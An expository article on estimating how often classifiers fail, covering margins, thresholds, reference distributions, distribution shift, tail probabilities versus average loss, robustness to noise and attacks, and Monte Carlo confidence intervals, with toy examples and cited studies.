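# Estimating how often a classifier fails: margin tail probabilities and distribution shift

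## What is the failure probability of a classifier?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a camera image "red light", "amber light" or "green light", or an email "spam" or "not spam". Its failure probability is the chance that it gets an input wrong, or comes too close to getting it wrong, when inputs are drawn from a stated probability distribution. For a good classifier, this probability can be too small to measure with an ordinary test, but it still matters wherever a single failure has serious consequences.

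Probabilities too small to measure by counting can be estimated with rare-event simulation, a branch of statistics. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applies it to image classifiers, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applies it to driving software, and *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) applies it to language models. All three use a safety score for each outcome, a threshold below which the outcome counts as a failure, and a distribution of inputs.

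### Scores, margins and the threshold

Most modern classifiers compute a score for each class, called a logit, and output the class with the highest score. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction, in which a neural network turns the input x into a list of numerical features and each class has its own list of weights. The score of a class is the sum of the features, weighted by that class's weights.

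Suppose an image of a traffic light gets 4.1 for red, 2.6 for amber and −0.3 for green. The classifier outputs red. The margin is the lead of the correct class over its nearest rival:

f(x) = score of the correct class − highest score of any other class

If the light is red, the margin is 4.1 − 2.6 = 1.5. If it is amber, the same scores give 2.6 − 4.1 = −1.5, and if it is green, they give −0.3 − 4.1 = −4.4. The classifier is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative, and a larger absolute value means a clearer result.

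The softmax, a standard formula, converts scores to probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. It turns the three scores above into 81%, 18% and 1%. The margin is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the correct class's probability to its nearest rival's. A margin of 1.5 therefore means the correct class is about 4.5 times as probable as that rival, and a margin of 3 means it is about 20 times as probable.

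Papers differ on the sign of the margin. Webb and colleagues subtract the reference class's score from the rival's, so a value of zero or more means failure. Training methods often minimise this reversed quantity, called the "margin loss", as *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) does. Here a higher margin is always safer, and results from papers that use the opposite convention have their signs reversed.

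An outcome counts as a failure when its margin is below a threshold γ (gamma). With γ = 0, failures are just errors, while γ = 1 also includes correct answers with a margin below 1, which is useful when near misses are a warning.

Any γ other than zero needs some care because margins depend on the scale of the scores. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that multiplying the weights in a network's last layer by a positive constant multiplies every margin by that constant but leaves every classification unchanged. Doubling the traffic-light scores, for example, raises the margin from 1.5 to 3 without making the classifier any better. A margin below 1 can therefore be narrow in one network and wide in another. Raw margins can also fail to distinguish genuine labels from random ones. *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017) reports that a network's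 margins on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, looked much alike in both cases. Comparisons between networks need γ = 0 or some normalisation of the scores, but a positive γ is fine within one fixed network.

### The reference distribution and p_γ

The margin belongs to a single input. To get a probability, someone has to say how inputs arise. The reference distribution P0 is that statement, and the failure probability is

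p_γ = P0(f(X) < γ),

the probability that an input X drawn from P0 has a margin below γ. Norden and colleagues use exactly this form, although their f is not a classifier's margin. Theirs scores a simulated drive, for instance by the smallest distance to any other object, and P0 describes ordinary traffic. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, write "≤ γ" in place of "< γ". The difference vanishes whenever the margin has no positive chance of landing exactly on γ.

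A failure probability thus describes a classifier together with a P0, and choosing P0 takes work. Norden and colleagues fit a model of driver behaviour to recorded highway traffic. Wu and Hilton instead define artificial distributions in which each piece of text is independent of the others. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the "operational profile", a software engineering term for the probability of each possible input in actual use, and estimate it by smoothing over a data set. This works if the data set is a random sample of real use. They concede that it often is not, because people tend to collect training data with as many examples of rare classes as of common ones.

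The same worry applies to ordinary test accuracy, because the error rate on a test set estimates p_γ at γ = 0, with P0 being whatever process produced the test set. Sinha and colleagues also point out that, since they take P0 as given, every failure they count lies inside the modelled domain by definition. An input that is impossible under P0 therefore contributes nothing to p_γ, however badly the classifier would handle it.

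A toy case makes the definition concrete. Let the input be a single number X with a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the margin be f(X) = 5 + X. One classifier that behaves this way gives the correct class a score of 5 + X and its two rivals scores of 0 and −1. The average margin is 5, and a failure at threshold γ happens when X falls below γ − 5. The exact probabilities come from the normal distribution:

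| Threshold γ | Failure when X is below | p_γ | Roughly one input in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 3,500,000 |
| 1 | −4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,000 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 740 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.28 × 10⁻² | 44 |

p_γ shrinks by a larger factor with each step down in γ, by 17 between γ = 3 and γ = 2, by 43 between 2 and 1, and by 110 between 1 and 0. Real margins have no such formula, so p_γ has to be estimated. The toy case is useful because the right answer is known in advance.

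### What is random?

In the toy case, only the input is random. Published "failure probabilities" do not all use this set-up, so two of them can differ by orders of magnitude and both be correct.

If the input is random and the classifier is deterministic, the failure probability is p_γ as defined above. Zhao, Huang and colleagues call their version the probability of misclassification per input. The same holds for language models that always output the token (a word or word fragment) with the highest score. Wu and Hilton study this setting, as do Parulekar and Liu (2026) in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The event they consider is that a particular token t scores higher than all the others. This setting has an unwanted class but no correct one, so the margin, signed so that positive values are safe, is the highest score among the other tokens minus the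 score of t. The model fails when this margin is below zero.

Other work fixes one input, such as a photograph, and considers the probability that the classifier fails when random noise is added to it. One minus this probability is the classifier's probabilistic robustness near that input. Webb and colleagues estimate the failure probability for noise spread evenly over a small region around the image. In the toy case, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, an input at X = −4 has margin 1, and the noise pushes the margin below zero 2.3% of the time. For an input at X = 0, the probability is around 10⁻²³.

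*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) lists the average of these local numbers over all arriving inputs as total statistical robustness. This average still differs from p_γ for clean inputs. In the toy example, an input drawn from P0 and then disturbed by that noise has a negative margin with probability 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 13 times the probability for clean inputs, because the noise spreads the inputs more widely.

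Finally, the model's own output may be random. A chatbot usually does not pick the top-scoring token. It draws one at random according to the softmax probabilities, and the same question can get a harmless answer on Monday and a harmful one on Tuesday. If the traffic-light classifier worked like that, it would give a wrong answer to the red light 19% of the time despite its positive margin. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore start from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that one sampled answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. They build two further quantities on it. The behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some cut-off. This is p_γ again, with the negative of the elicitation probability in the role of f. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least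 one bad answer when n queries get one answer each:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of query i.

The behaviour frequency can be zero even when the aggregate risk is high. If each of 1,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the cut-off is one half, the behaviour frequency is zero but the aggregate risk is 63%. A developer who reports only the behaviour frequency would miss this risk.

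### Which answer counts as correct?

Computing the margin as defined requires a label giving the input's correct class. Test sets have human labels, but the millions of new inputs that a simulation might draw from P0 do not.

When the inputs are noisy versions of a fixed image, we can define failure without a label by comparing the classifier's prediction on the noisy image with its prediction on the clean one. Webb and colleagues define their margin this way, and Zhao's 2025 guide defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that the output stays the same. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) uses the true label instead. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for training methods, uses the label y in its formula but describes the result as the probability that the prediction "remains unchanged".

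The two definitions agree when the clean prediction is right, but can give opposite results when it is wrong. Suppose the traffic light with scores 4.1, 2.6 and −0.3 is actually amber, and small noise never changes the output "red". The failure probability is 0 measured against the original prediction and 1 measured against the label. Zhao, Huang and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that answers "dogs" to everything, which is perfectly robust but useless. A failure probability measured without labels describes stability, and it supports a claim about errors only together with evidence that the clean predictions were right.

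Their own attempt to get labels with little effort shows how hard the problem is. They assume that inputs of different classes are always at least some minimum distance apart, so if they cut the input space into small enough cells, each cell has a single correct label. In their demonstration on a unit square, they estimate this distance from the data at about 0.004 and use 250 × 250 cells. A cell whose data points share one label takes that label. If the labels conflict, they cautiously assume that the classifier always fails in that cell. Many cells contain no data, and these are labeled by a vote among the classifier's own predictions. This step assumes that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell. It also makes the estimate depend on the classifier's predictions again, which the labels were meant to prevent. Photographs have far more dimensions than a square, so nearly every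 cell would be empty.

### When inputs in use differ from P0

Distribution shift is a difference between P0 and the distribution of inputs the classifier receives in use. Surveys such as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) usually group shifts by what changes in the joint distribution of inputs x and correct labels y.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In label shift, the class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before, as when a disease becomes more common but scans of sick patients still resemble earlier ones. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls this prior probability shift and notes that its difference from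 covariate shift is subtle. In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but their correct labels change. For example, if a city legalises turning right on red, the correct label for the same photograph changes from "stop" to "may turn".

Distribution shift can change p_γ in two ways. Covariate and label shifts change which inputs X arrive, but not the margin of a given input. Concept shift changes the margin function f itself, because f is defined using the correct class, which is now different. This change cannot be detected from the inputs alone. An increase in the number of queries from the same P0 is not a shift, since it produces more failures at the same failure probability.

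To measure the size of a shift, we start from the density ratio, which is how many times as likely an input is under one distribution as under another. Suppose 50% of images are night images under P0 and 90% are night images in use, the rest are day images, and the distribution within each group is unchanged. Then every night image is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely in use as under P0, and every day image is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as likely.

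The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the inputs met in use, measured in nats. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For the night images it is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37 nats. The direction matters, because averaging over P0 with the ratio inverted gives 0.51 nats for the same pair.

In the toy case, let the mean of X move from 0 to −1 and leave everything else unchanged. The average margin drops from 5 to 4. The ratio of the new density to the old one at x is e^(−x − 1/2), so an input at x = 0 is now 0.61 times as likely as before, and an input at x = −5, the edge of failure for γ = 0, is 90 times as likely. The logarithm of the ratio is −x − 1/2, and since x averages −1 under the shifted distribution, the logarithm averages 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 nats there. For two normal distributions with standard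 deviation 1 whose means differ by d, this average is d²/2 nats, and swapping the two distributions doesn't change it.

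## Why measure the tail instead of the average loss?

When the mean of X moved from 0 to −1, the toy classifier's average margin fell only from 5 to 4, but its failure probability at γ = 0 rose from 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, 110 times as high. An average over P0 can change by a very different amount than the probability in the tail (the low end of the margin's distribution), and the two measures can rank a pair of classifiers in opposite orders.

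Developers mostly report averages, such as accuracy or mean loss, where loss is a number that grows as an answer gets worse. The case for also measuring p_γ rests on four premises: some errors are much worse than others, the worst errors have low margins, the classifier makes many decisions, and people set acceptable risk as a rate. Each premise holds only for some uses.

### The premises

When an app sorts holiday photographs, its mistakes are all about equally minor, so accuracy is a sensible summary of its performance. By contrast, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical car company for which a single at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million faultless miles. If an accident happens with probability p per mile, the expected value of a mile is about 1 − 10⁸ × p, in units of the benefit of one safe mile. That is 0.9 at p = 10⁻⁹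 and −9 at p = 10⁻⁷. Ordinary miles would have to be ten times as valuable to break even at the higher accident rate, so the decision to deploy depends almost entirely on whether the rate is below 10⁻⁸.

How closely a low score tracks harm depends on what the score measures. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) score a simulated drive by the shortest time to collision with another road user, so a low score means a collision or something close to one. A classifier's margin is less closely tied to harm. Every wrong answer has a negative margin, so the tail contains all the harmful errors but also the minor ones. Reading an amber light as red wastes a few seconds, while reading red as green may kill someone and is no safer at a margin of −0.1 than at −4.

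One fix is to use a margin for the dangerous mistake alone, such as the score of "red" minus the score of "green" on images of red lights. Another is to choose a P0 that reflects how damaging different violations are, as Webb and colleagues suggest. If the harm from an error is unrelated to the score, p_γ is the wrong thing to measure.

The number of decisions matters because small probabilities add up. If each of n decisions fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the toy classifier with p = 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, this is 2.8% after 100,000 decisions, 25% after a million and 94% after ten million. A camera system that classifies ten images a second makes ten million decisions in under 12 days of continuous use. Its decisions aren't independent, though, because consecutive images of the same traffic light are nearly identical. The expected number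 of failures is still np, but they will be grouped into fewer, longer incidents, so the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives.

Finally, safety engineers tend to state acceptable risk as a rate. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) says a system can be deemed safe if testers have adequately explored the possible disturbances without finding a failure, or if they have found that the failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. Webb and colleagues likewise assume that most practical applications have some acceptable level of risk above zero. Engineers can't check a mean loss against such a limit without knowing much more about how the losses are distributed.

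### Two classifiers

The toy classifier, A, has margin 5 + X. A second classifier, B, has margin 6 + 1.5X on the same inputs, so its margin is normally distributed with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5. B's margin is usually larger than A's, but it varies more.

We can compare them by the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), which is a common training loss. For two classes, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the softmax gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.0067 at a margin of 5, 0.69 at a margin of 0 and 5.0067 at a margin of −5.

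| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean margin | 5 | 6 |
| Mean logistic loss | 0.0110 | 0.0074 |
| Failure probability at γ = 0 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Expected failures in a million decisions | 0.29 | 32 |
| Chance of at least one failure in 100,000 decisions | 2.8% | 96% |

B has the better mean margin and the better mean loss, and it fails about 110 times as often.

The mean loss barely reflects this because failures contribute only 0.002% of it for A and 0.4% for B. About 95% of A's mean loss comes from inputs with margins between 2 and 6, all of which A classifies correctly. Training or selecting by mean logistic loss therefore mostly rewards slightly higher confidence on inputs the classifier already gets right.

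The mean loss gives only a weak upper bound on the error rate. Every error has a logistic loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so the error rate can't exceed the mean loss divided by 0.69. The bound is 1.6% for A and 1.1% for B. Both bounds are correct, but they are far above the true rates and put the two classifiers in the wrong order.

Whether A or B is the better choice depends on how bad a failure is. Suppose each failure adds a penalty K to the logistic loss. The average loss is then 0.0110 + 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ × K for A and 0.0074 + 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ × K for B, so A is better once K exceeds about 110. A correct answer with margin 5 has a loss of 0.0067, so a failure must be roughly 17,000 times as bad as such an answer for A to be better. In the example of Uesato and colleagues, the corresponding ratio is 100 million. For the holiday photographs it might be 10, and B would be a good choice.

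### Two racing agents

A and B are constructed to disagree, but Sinha and colleagues found a similar, milder disagreement between two existing systems, AttentionAgentRacer and WorldModelRacer. They tested both on CarRacing, a simulated driving task in which a program receives only the screen's pixels as input and earns a reward for each run. P0 is a distribution over 24 numbers that determine the shape of the track. Both programs rely on deep neural networks, and neither comes with any guarantee.

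Across 2 million trials, AttentionAgentRacer and WorldModelRacer had average rewards of 903 and 899, with standard deviations of 49 and 46. By these figures, the two programs perform about equally well. Sinha and colleagues then counted a reward of 150 or less as a failure, and got failure probabilities of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for AttentionAgentRacer and 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ for WorldModelRacer. AttentionAgentRacer therefore fails about 2.6 times as often, despite its slightly higher average.

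According to the paper, these reference values are estimates with non-negligible uncertainty. If each comes from 2 million runs, they correspond to about 50 and 19 failures, with typical errors of 14% and 23%. The order of the two programs is then fairly secure, but the true ratio of their failure rates could plausibly be anywhere between 1.5 and 4.5. Neural bridge sampling, the paper's own method, gave the same order with at most 100,000 runs.

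The standard deviations would not have helped either. A reward of 150 is about 15 standard deviations below AttentionAgentRacer's mean. If rewards followed a normal distribution, a run that bad would have a probability near 10⁻⁵³, but the observed probability is 48 orders of magnitude higher. We can only estimate the tail from the mean and standard deviation if we already know the shape of the distribution, as we do for A and B but rarely do for real systems.

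### Can it fail, where does it fail, how often does it fail?

Estimating p_γ, the probability of failure under P0, is one of several ways to examine a system for rare failures. Formal verification tries to prove that no allowed input causes a failure. Falsification searches for any input that causes one. Most-likely failure analysis, a variant of falsification, searches for the failing input with the highest probability under P0.

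Verification finds that both toy classifiers can fail, because a normally distributed X can take any value. Falsification might return the same failure, X = −7, for both. The most likely failure is X = −5 for A and X = −4 for B, and −4 is 90 times as likely as −5. That is close to the true ratio of their failure probabilities, 110, but only because each classifier has a single failure region on a line. With many input dimensions, the two ratios can differ greatly, because one system may have a very likely failing input with almost no others near it, while another may have an enormous number of failing inputs that are each improbable.

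A proof is better than an estimate when one is available. If X could only lie between −4.5 and 4.5, a verifier could prove that A's margin never falls below 0.5 and that B's falls as low as −0.75. But proofs are hard to get for real systems. Verification requires access to the system's internals and must cover every possible execution, so, as Corso and colleagues note, it often doesn't scale to large problems. Webb and colleagues add that the problem is NP-hard for neural networks, so any algorithm's running time is unlikely to stay manageable as networks grow.

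Sometimes nobody can specify the property to prove. O'Kelly and colleagues describe a self-driving car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. Whether this is correct depends on the danger to everyone nearby, and a specification that covered such cases would be mostly a list of exceptions. Any driving policy can also end up in a crash that another driver causes, so no policy satisfies the specification "never crashes".

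A proof also holds only for the inputs it covers. Researchers had proved that a neural network controller for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car has to get up a hill, earns a reward above 90 from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting velocity, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and ran 50 million simulations. The controller missed the target reward with probability 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

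Falsification, or searching for failures, scales much better and is the natural tool for debugging. Uesato and colleagues trained a model to predict which starting conditions would make an agent fail, using data from earlier, weaker versions of the agent. For a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing, random testing needed a median of 110,000 episodes to find one fall, and the guided search needed 33. On a driving task the medians were 1,000 and 5. Finding a fall within 33 attempts doesn't mean the agent is bad, because the search picks starting conditions to cause falls. Uesato and colleagues also point out that if a search knew every starting condition's chance of failure, the fastest way to find failures would be to repeat the worst one. That could produce any number of failures without showing how often they happen in ordinary use.

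*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) observes that falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Estimation has to find all the regions that contribute much to p_γ, so it tends to produce examples of failures as well. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) focuses on estimation because the failures it finds also solve the falsification problem, and the most likely of them solves the problem of finding the most likely failure. In CarRacing, the failures that Sinha and colleagues sampled showed that AttentionAgentRacer fails in two distinct ways and WorldModelRacer in one.

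Estimating the probability of failure can't establish that failures are impossible, and the estimate is only as good as P0. Estimating a probability is wasted effort if a short proof can rule out failures, or if a single counterexample is enough to send the system back for repair.

### Is p_γ an average too?

The tail probability p_γ is the average under P0 of a 0–1 loss, which equals 1 when the margin is below γ and 0 otherwise. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, use this fact to treat failure probability as one of a general family of average losses. The car company's calculation is also an average, with accidents counted at their true cost. On this view, measuring the tail instead of the average loss means choosing a different loss to average.

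The objection is right. The problem with B is that the logistic loss weights failures in a way that has nothing to do with their consequences. A developer who knew how much harm every outcome causes could average that harm and ignore p_γ. Few developers know this, and a failure probability lets them measure how often failures happen first and debate the harm separately.

An absolute error of 0.1 percentage points is excellent for ordinary accuracy, but an estimate with that error would be too coarse to distinguish A from B, or either of them from a perfect classifier. Researchers who study rare failures therefore judge an estimate by its ratio to the true value. Uesato and colleagues ask for an estimate that is within a factor ρ of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. With ρ = 2 and δ = 0.05, an estimate for A would have to lie between 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ in at least 95% of attempts.

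Relative accuracy isn't always necessary. Wang and colleagues estimate the average failure probability over a data set when random noise disturbs each image, and find that one noisy copy per image is often enough. A few fragile images dominate this average, so even a millionfold error in the estimate for a robust input, such as X = 0 in the toy case with noise, barely changes it. Relative accuracy matters when the average is tiny or when the question is about a single input.

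### How bad is a failure, and can anyone see it coming?

p_γ counts a margin just below γ and a margin far below it as the same event. B's failures are worse than A's as well as more frequent: the average margin among failures is −0.34 for B and −0.19 for A. If severity grows as the score falls, as it does when the score is the distance to a pedestrian, p_γ discards useful information.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of cases, so it reflects how large those losses are. If the loss is the negative of the margin, comparing CVaR amounts to comparing mean margins in the worst cases. In the worst 10%, A averages 3.25 and B 3.37, so B is ahead. A is ahead in the worst 1%, with 2.33 against 2.00, and in the worst millionth, with 0.05 against −1.42. With the 0–1 loss, CVaR at any α larger than p_γ is p_γ/α, so it carries the same information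 as p_γ.

CVaR needs a loss whose size is meaningful, whereas p_γ needs only a line between acceptable and unacceptable outcomes. CVaR is also difficult to estimate when a few cases are far worse than the rest. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes this pattern as common among AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, where most failures are harmless and some are catastrophic. A count of failures would then include mostly harmless ones, and a sample might contain no catastrophic ones. The same work holds that safety depends on both the frequency and the consequences of violations. The practical response is to report a separate failure probability for each level of harm.

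A failure rate also doesn't measure whether people can catch a failure in time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that good average performance is of limited value if users cannot anticipate when an agent will fail, and it tests whether the agent's confidence separates successes from failures. The point applies to p_γ as much as to accuracy. A medical classifier that is wrong on one scan in 10,000, but always reports low confidence when it is wrong, may be safer than one that is wrong on one in 100,000 with complete confidence, because a doctor can check the doubtful scans. A user who doesn't know the correct label can't compute the margin. They can see only how far the top class leads the runner-up, and that lead can be large even when the answer is wrong.

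### Which threshold?

Any single γ is a choice, and a convenient choice can decide the comparison.

| Threshold γ | p_γ for A | p_γ for B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 110 |
| 1 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.29 × 10⁻⁴ | 14 |
| 2 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 3.83 × 10⁻³ | 2.8 |
| 3 | 2.28 × 10⁻² | 2.28 × 10⁻² | 1 |
| 4 | 0.159 | 0.091 | 0.57 |

The two curves cross at γ = 3. Someone who wanted to make B look better could set the threshold at 4 and truthfully report that B falls below it less often than A. Fixing γ in advance for a stated reason prevents this, as does publishing p_γ for the whole range of thresholds so that readers can apply their own.

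A curve is also more useful for design. Sinha and colleagues simulated two rockets that have to land upright on a pad in gusty wind. The score is the negative of the rocket's distance from the centre of the pad at touchdown, so each threshold corresponds to a pad of a certain radius. For a pad with a 15-metre radius, the rockets missed with probabilities of 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, so both designs failed to meet the study's limit of 10⁻⁵. With the whole curve, an engineer can also judge whether a larger pad would solve the problem or whether the rocket needs more thrust, which would reduce its payload.

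### When someone wants the system to fail

P0 describes inputs that arrive by chance. An attacker who can choose the input will pick one that fails and keep using it. The difference between 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ then matters little, because the risk depends on whether a failing input exists and how hard it is to find.

Researchers usually study a weaker attacker, who receives an ordinary input and can change it only slightly. Adversarial robustness is the ability to withstand every such change, whereas probabilistic robustness is the chance of withstanding a random one. In the toy case, suppose the attacker can move X by at most 1. A then fails whenever X starts below −4, so its failure probability rises from 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.17 × 10⁻⁵. B fails whenever X starts below −3, with probability 1.35 × 10⁻³. These are still failure probabilities under P0, but the margin is now the lowest one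 the attacker can reach from each input.

Worst-case robustness can be misleading when there is no attacker. Wang and colleagues give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans made noisy by imperfect equipment. Training against worst-case changes might make the network completely robust on 80% of scans but leave it easily confused by ordinary noise on the other 20%. A network that gives the right answer under 95% of random disturbances overall would misdiagnose fewer patients, even if an attacker could fool it on many more scans. Wang and colleagues present their own measure as a complement to worst-case robustness, which they consider highly appropriate where attacks are a real concern.

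Robustness to random noise also looks easier to achieve than worst-case robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves that, for some classes of problems, it takes no more data than ordinary learning and reduces accuracy very little, while worst-case robustness can require arbitrarily more data. The evidence from trained networks is less clear-cut.

PRBench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, compares 229 models trained by 13 methods. The figures below are for one architecture, ResNet-18, on the photographs of CIFAR-10. "Under attack" is the accuracy on images that a standard attack has altered step by step to raise the loss. The last two columns give the probability that the model still classifies an image correctly after random noise of two sizes is added, given that it classified the original correctly.

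| Training method | Accuracy | Under attack | Small noise (0.03) | Large noise (0.12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| On randomly noisy images | 94.17% | 0.05% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| On attacked images | 83.83% | 49.46% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The standard model withstands almost all small random noise but no attacks, so robustness to noise (probabilistic robustness) and robustness to attacks are different properties. Training on attacked images (adversarial training) improves both, while training on random noise improves only probabilistic robustness. From results like these, Zhang and colleagues propose what they call a bold hypothesis, that there may be little practical need for training methods aimed at probabilistic robustness alone.

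The last two columns leave out the images that each model gets wrong before noise is added. Multiplying by the accuracy gives a rough figure for all images. Under small noise, the standard model is right about 92.6% of the time and the adversarially trained one about 83.5%. Under large noise the order reverses, at 44.6% and 79.5%. So adversarial training gives probabilistic robustness "for free" only if losing 11 points of accuracy is acceptable or a lot of noise is expected. More generally, *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) argues that existing robustness measures often fundamentally disagree with one another, and that probabilistic ones can overestimate robustness because they leave the evaluator too much freedom. All the failure rates in the table are above 0.3%, and a ranking of models at that level need not hold at one failure in a million, as the crossing curves of A and B illustrate.

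Later work by a team that shares two members with PRBench's weakens the hypothesis somewhat. The probabilistic adversarial training of Zhang and colleagues generates attacked images but gives the most extreme ones less weight. In their tests on the same architecture and photographs, with large noise of size 0.2, correct answers stayed correct 80.62% of the time, against 77.03% after ordinary adversarial training and 78.77% for the best of the other methods. Accuracy under attack fell from 45.80% to 32.53%. This 13-point loss is large compared with a gain of under 4 points, though the paper calls it nominal. A manufacturer concerned only with sensor noise could reasonably accept it, but a bank that reads cheques, some of which forgers have altered, should not.

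## What can ordinary test samples show?

The simplest way to estimate p_γ, called naive Monte Carlo, is to draw N inputs from P0, compute each margin and report the fraction below γ. It needs no access to the classifier's internals, its estimates are right on average, and its accuracy doesn't depend on the dimension of the input. But it needs many samples when failures are rare.

### The relative error

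Give each draw a 1 if it fails and a 0 if it doesn't, and write p for p_γ. A single draw has mean p and variance p − p² = p(1 − p). The average of N independent draws has variance p(1 − p)/N, and the square root of that is the typical error of the estimate. Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(pN))

For small p, the relative error is close to 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of failures in the test. The estimate's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on the number of failures. A hundred failures give a relative error of 10%, and 10,000 give 1%.

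Solving for N shows that a relative error of ε takes (1 − p)/(pε²) samples. For the toy classifier, with margin 5 + X, a 10% error requires:

| Threshold γ | p_γ | Samples for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.28 × 10⁻² | 4,300 |
| 2 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 74,000 |
| 1 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 million |
| 0 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 350 million |

Norden and colleagues note that when the tail of f shrinks exponentially, the number of samples needed grows exponentially as the threshold moves outwards. The tail in the toy case is normal, so it shrinks faster than exponentially.

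A test that is too small can't give even a roughly correct failure rate. In a million samples, the toy classifier has no failures 75% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0. It has exactly one failure 22% of the time, which gives an estimate of 10⁻⁶, or 3.5 times the true rate. Every possible estimate is a whole number of millionths, so none is close to the true rate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷.

A small image classifier that processes 10,000 images a second can run 350 million samples in about ten hours, but a driving simulator that takes ten seconds per run would need 110 years on one machine. Bai and Lam (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators*, study the plain fraction for two reasons. Some developers can now run enormous numbers of samples, and the more efficient methods rely on assumptions that are hard to check for systems as complicated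 as self-driving cars and neural networks.

### What zero failures allow one to say

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from the estimate itself. After zero failures this interval runs from 0 to 0, implying that the failure rate is certainly zero. After one failure in N tests it runs from −0.96/N to 2.96/N, which includes impossible negative rates. A common rule of thumb is to trust the interval once the test has produced about 30 failures. Bai and Lam point out that this is circular, because inferring roughly 30 expected failures from 30 observed ones relies on the same kind of approximation.

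The exact binomial interval, or Clopper-Pearson interval, avoids the approximation. Its upper end is the value of p at which the probability of seeing this many failures or fewer is 2.5%, and its lower end is the value at which the probability of seeing this many or more is 2.5%. One failure in N tests gives an interval from 0.025/N to 5.6/N, so the two ends differ by a factor of 220. With 100 failures the interval is 81/N to 122/N. The exact interval contains the true p at least 95% of the time. Bai and Lam find that it is somewhat wider than necessary, because the number of failures is always a whole number.

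A classifier with failure probability p passes all N independent tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. So after N tests without a failure, we can state with 95% confidence that p is below 3/N, which is 0.0003 for 10,000 tests. The 95% means that if p were above 3/N, we would see no failures in N tests less than 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that p is below the bound, which would also depend on what we believed before testing.

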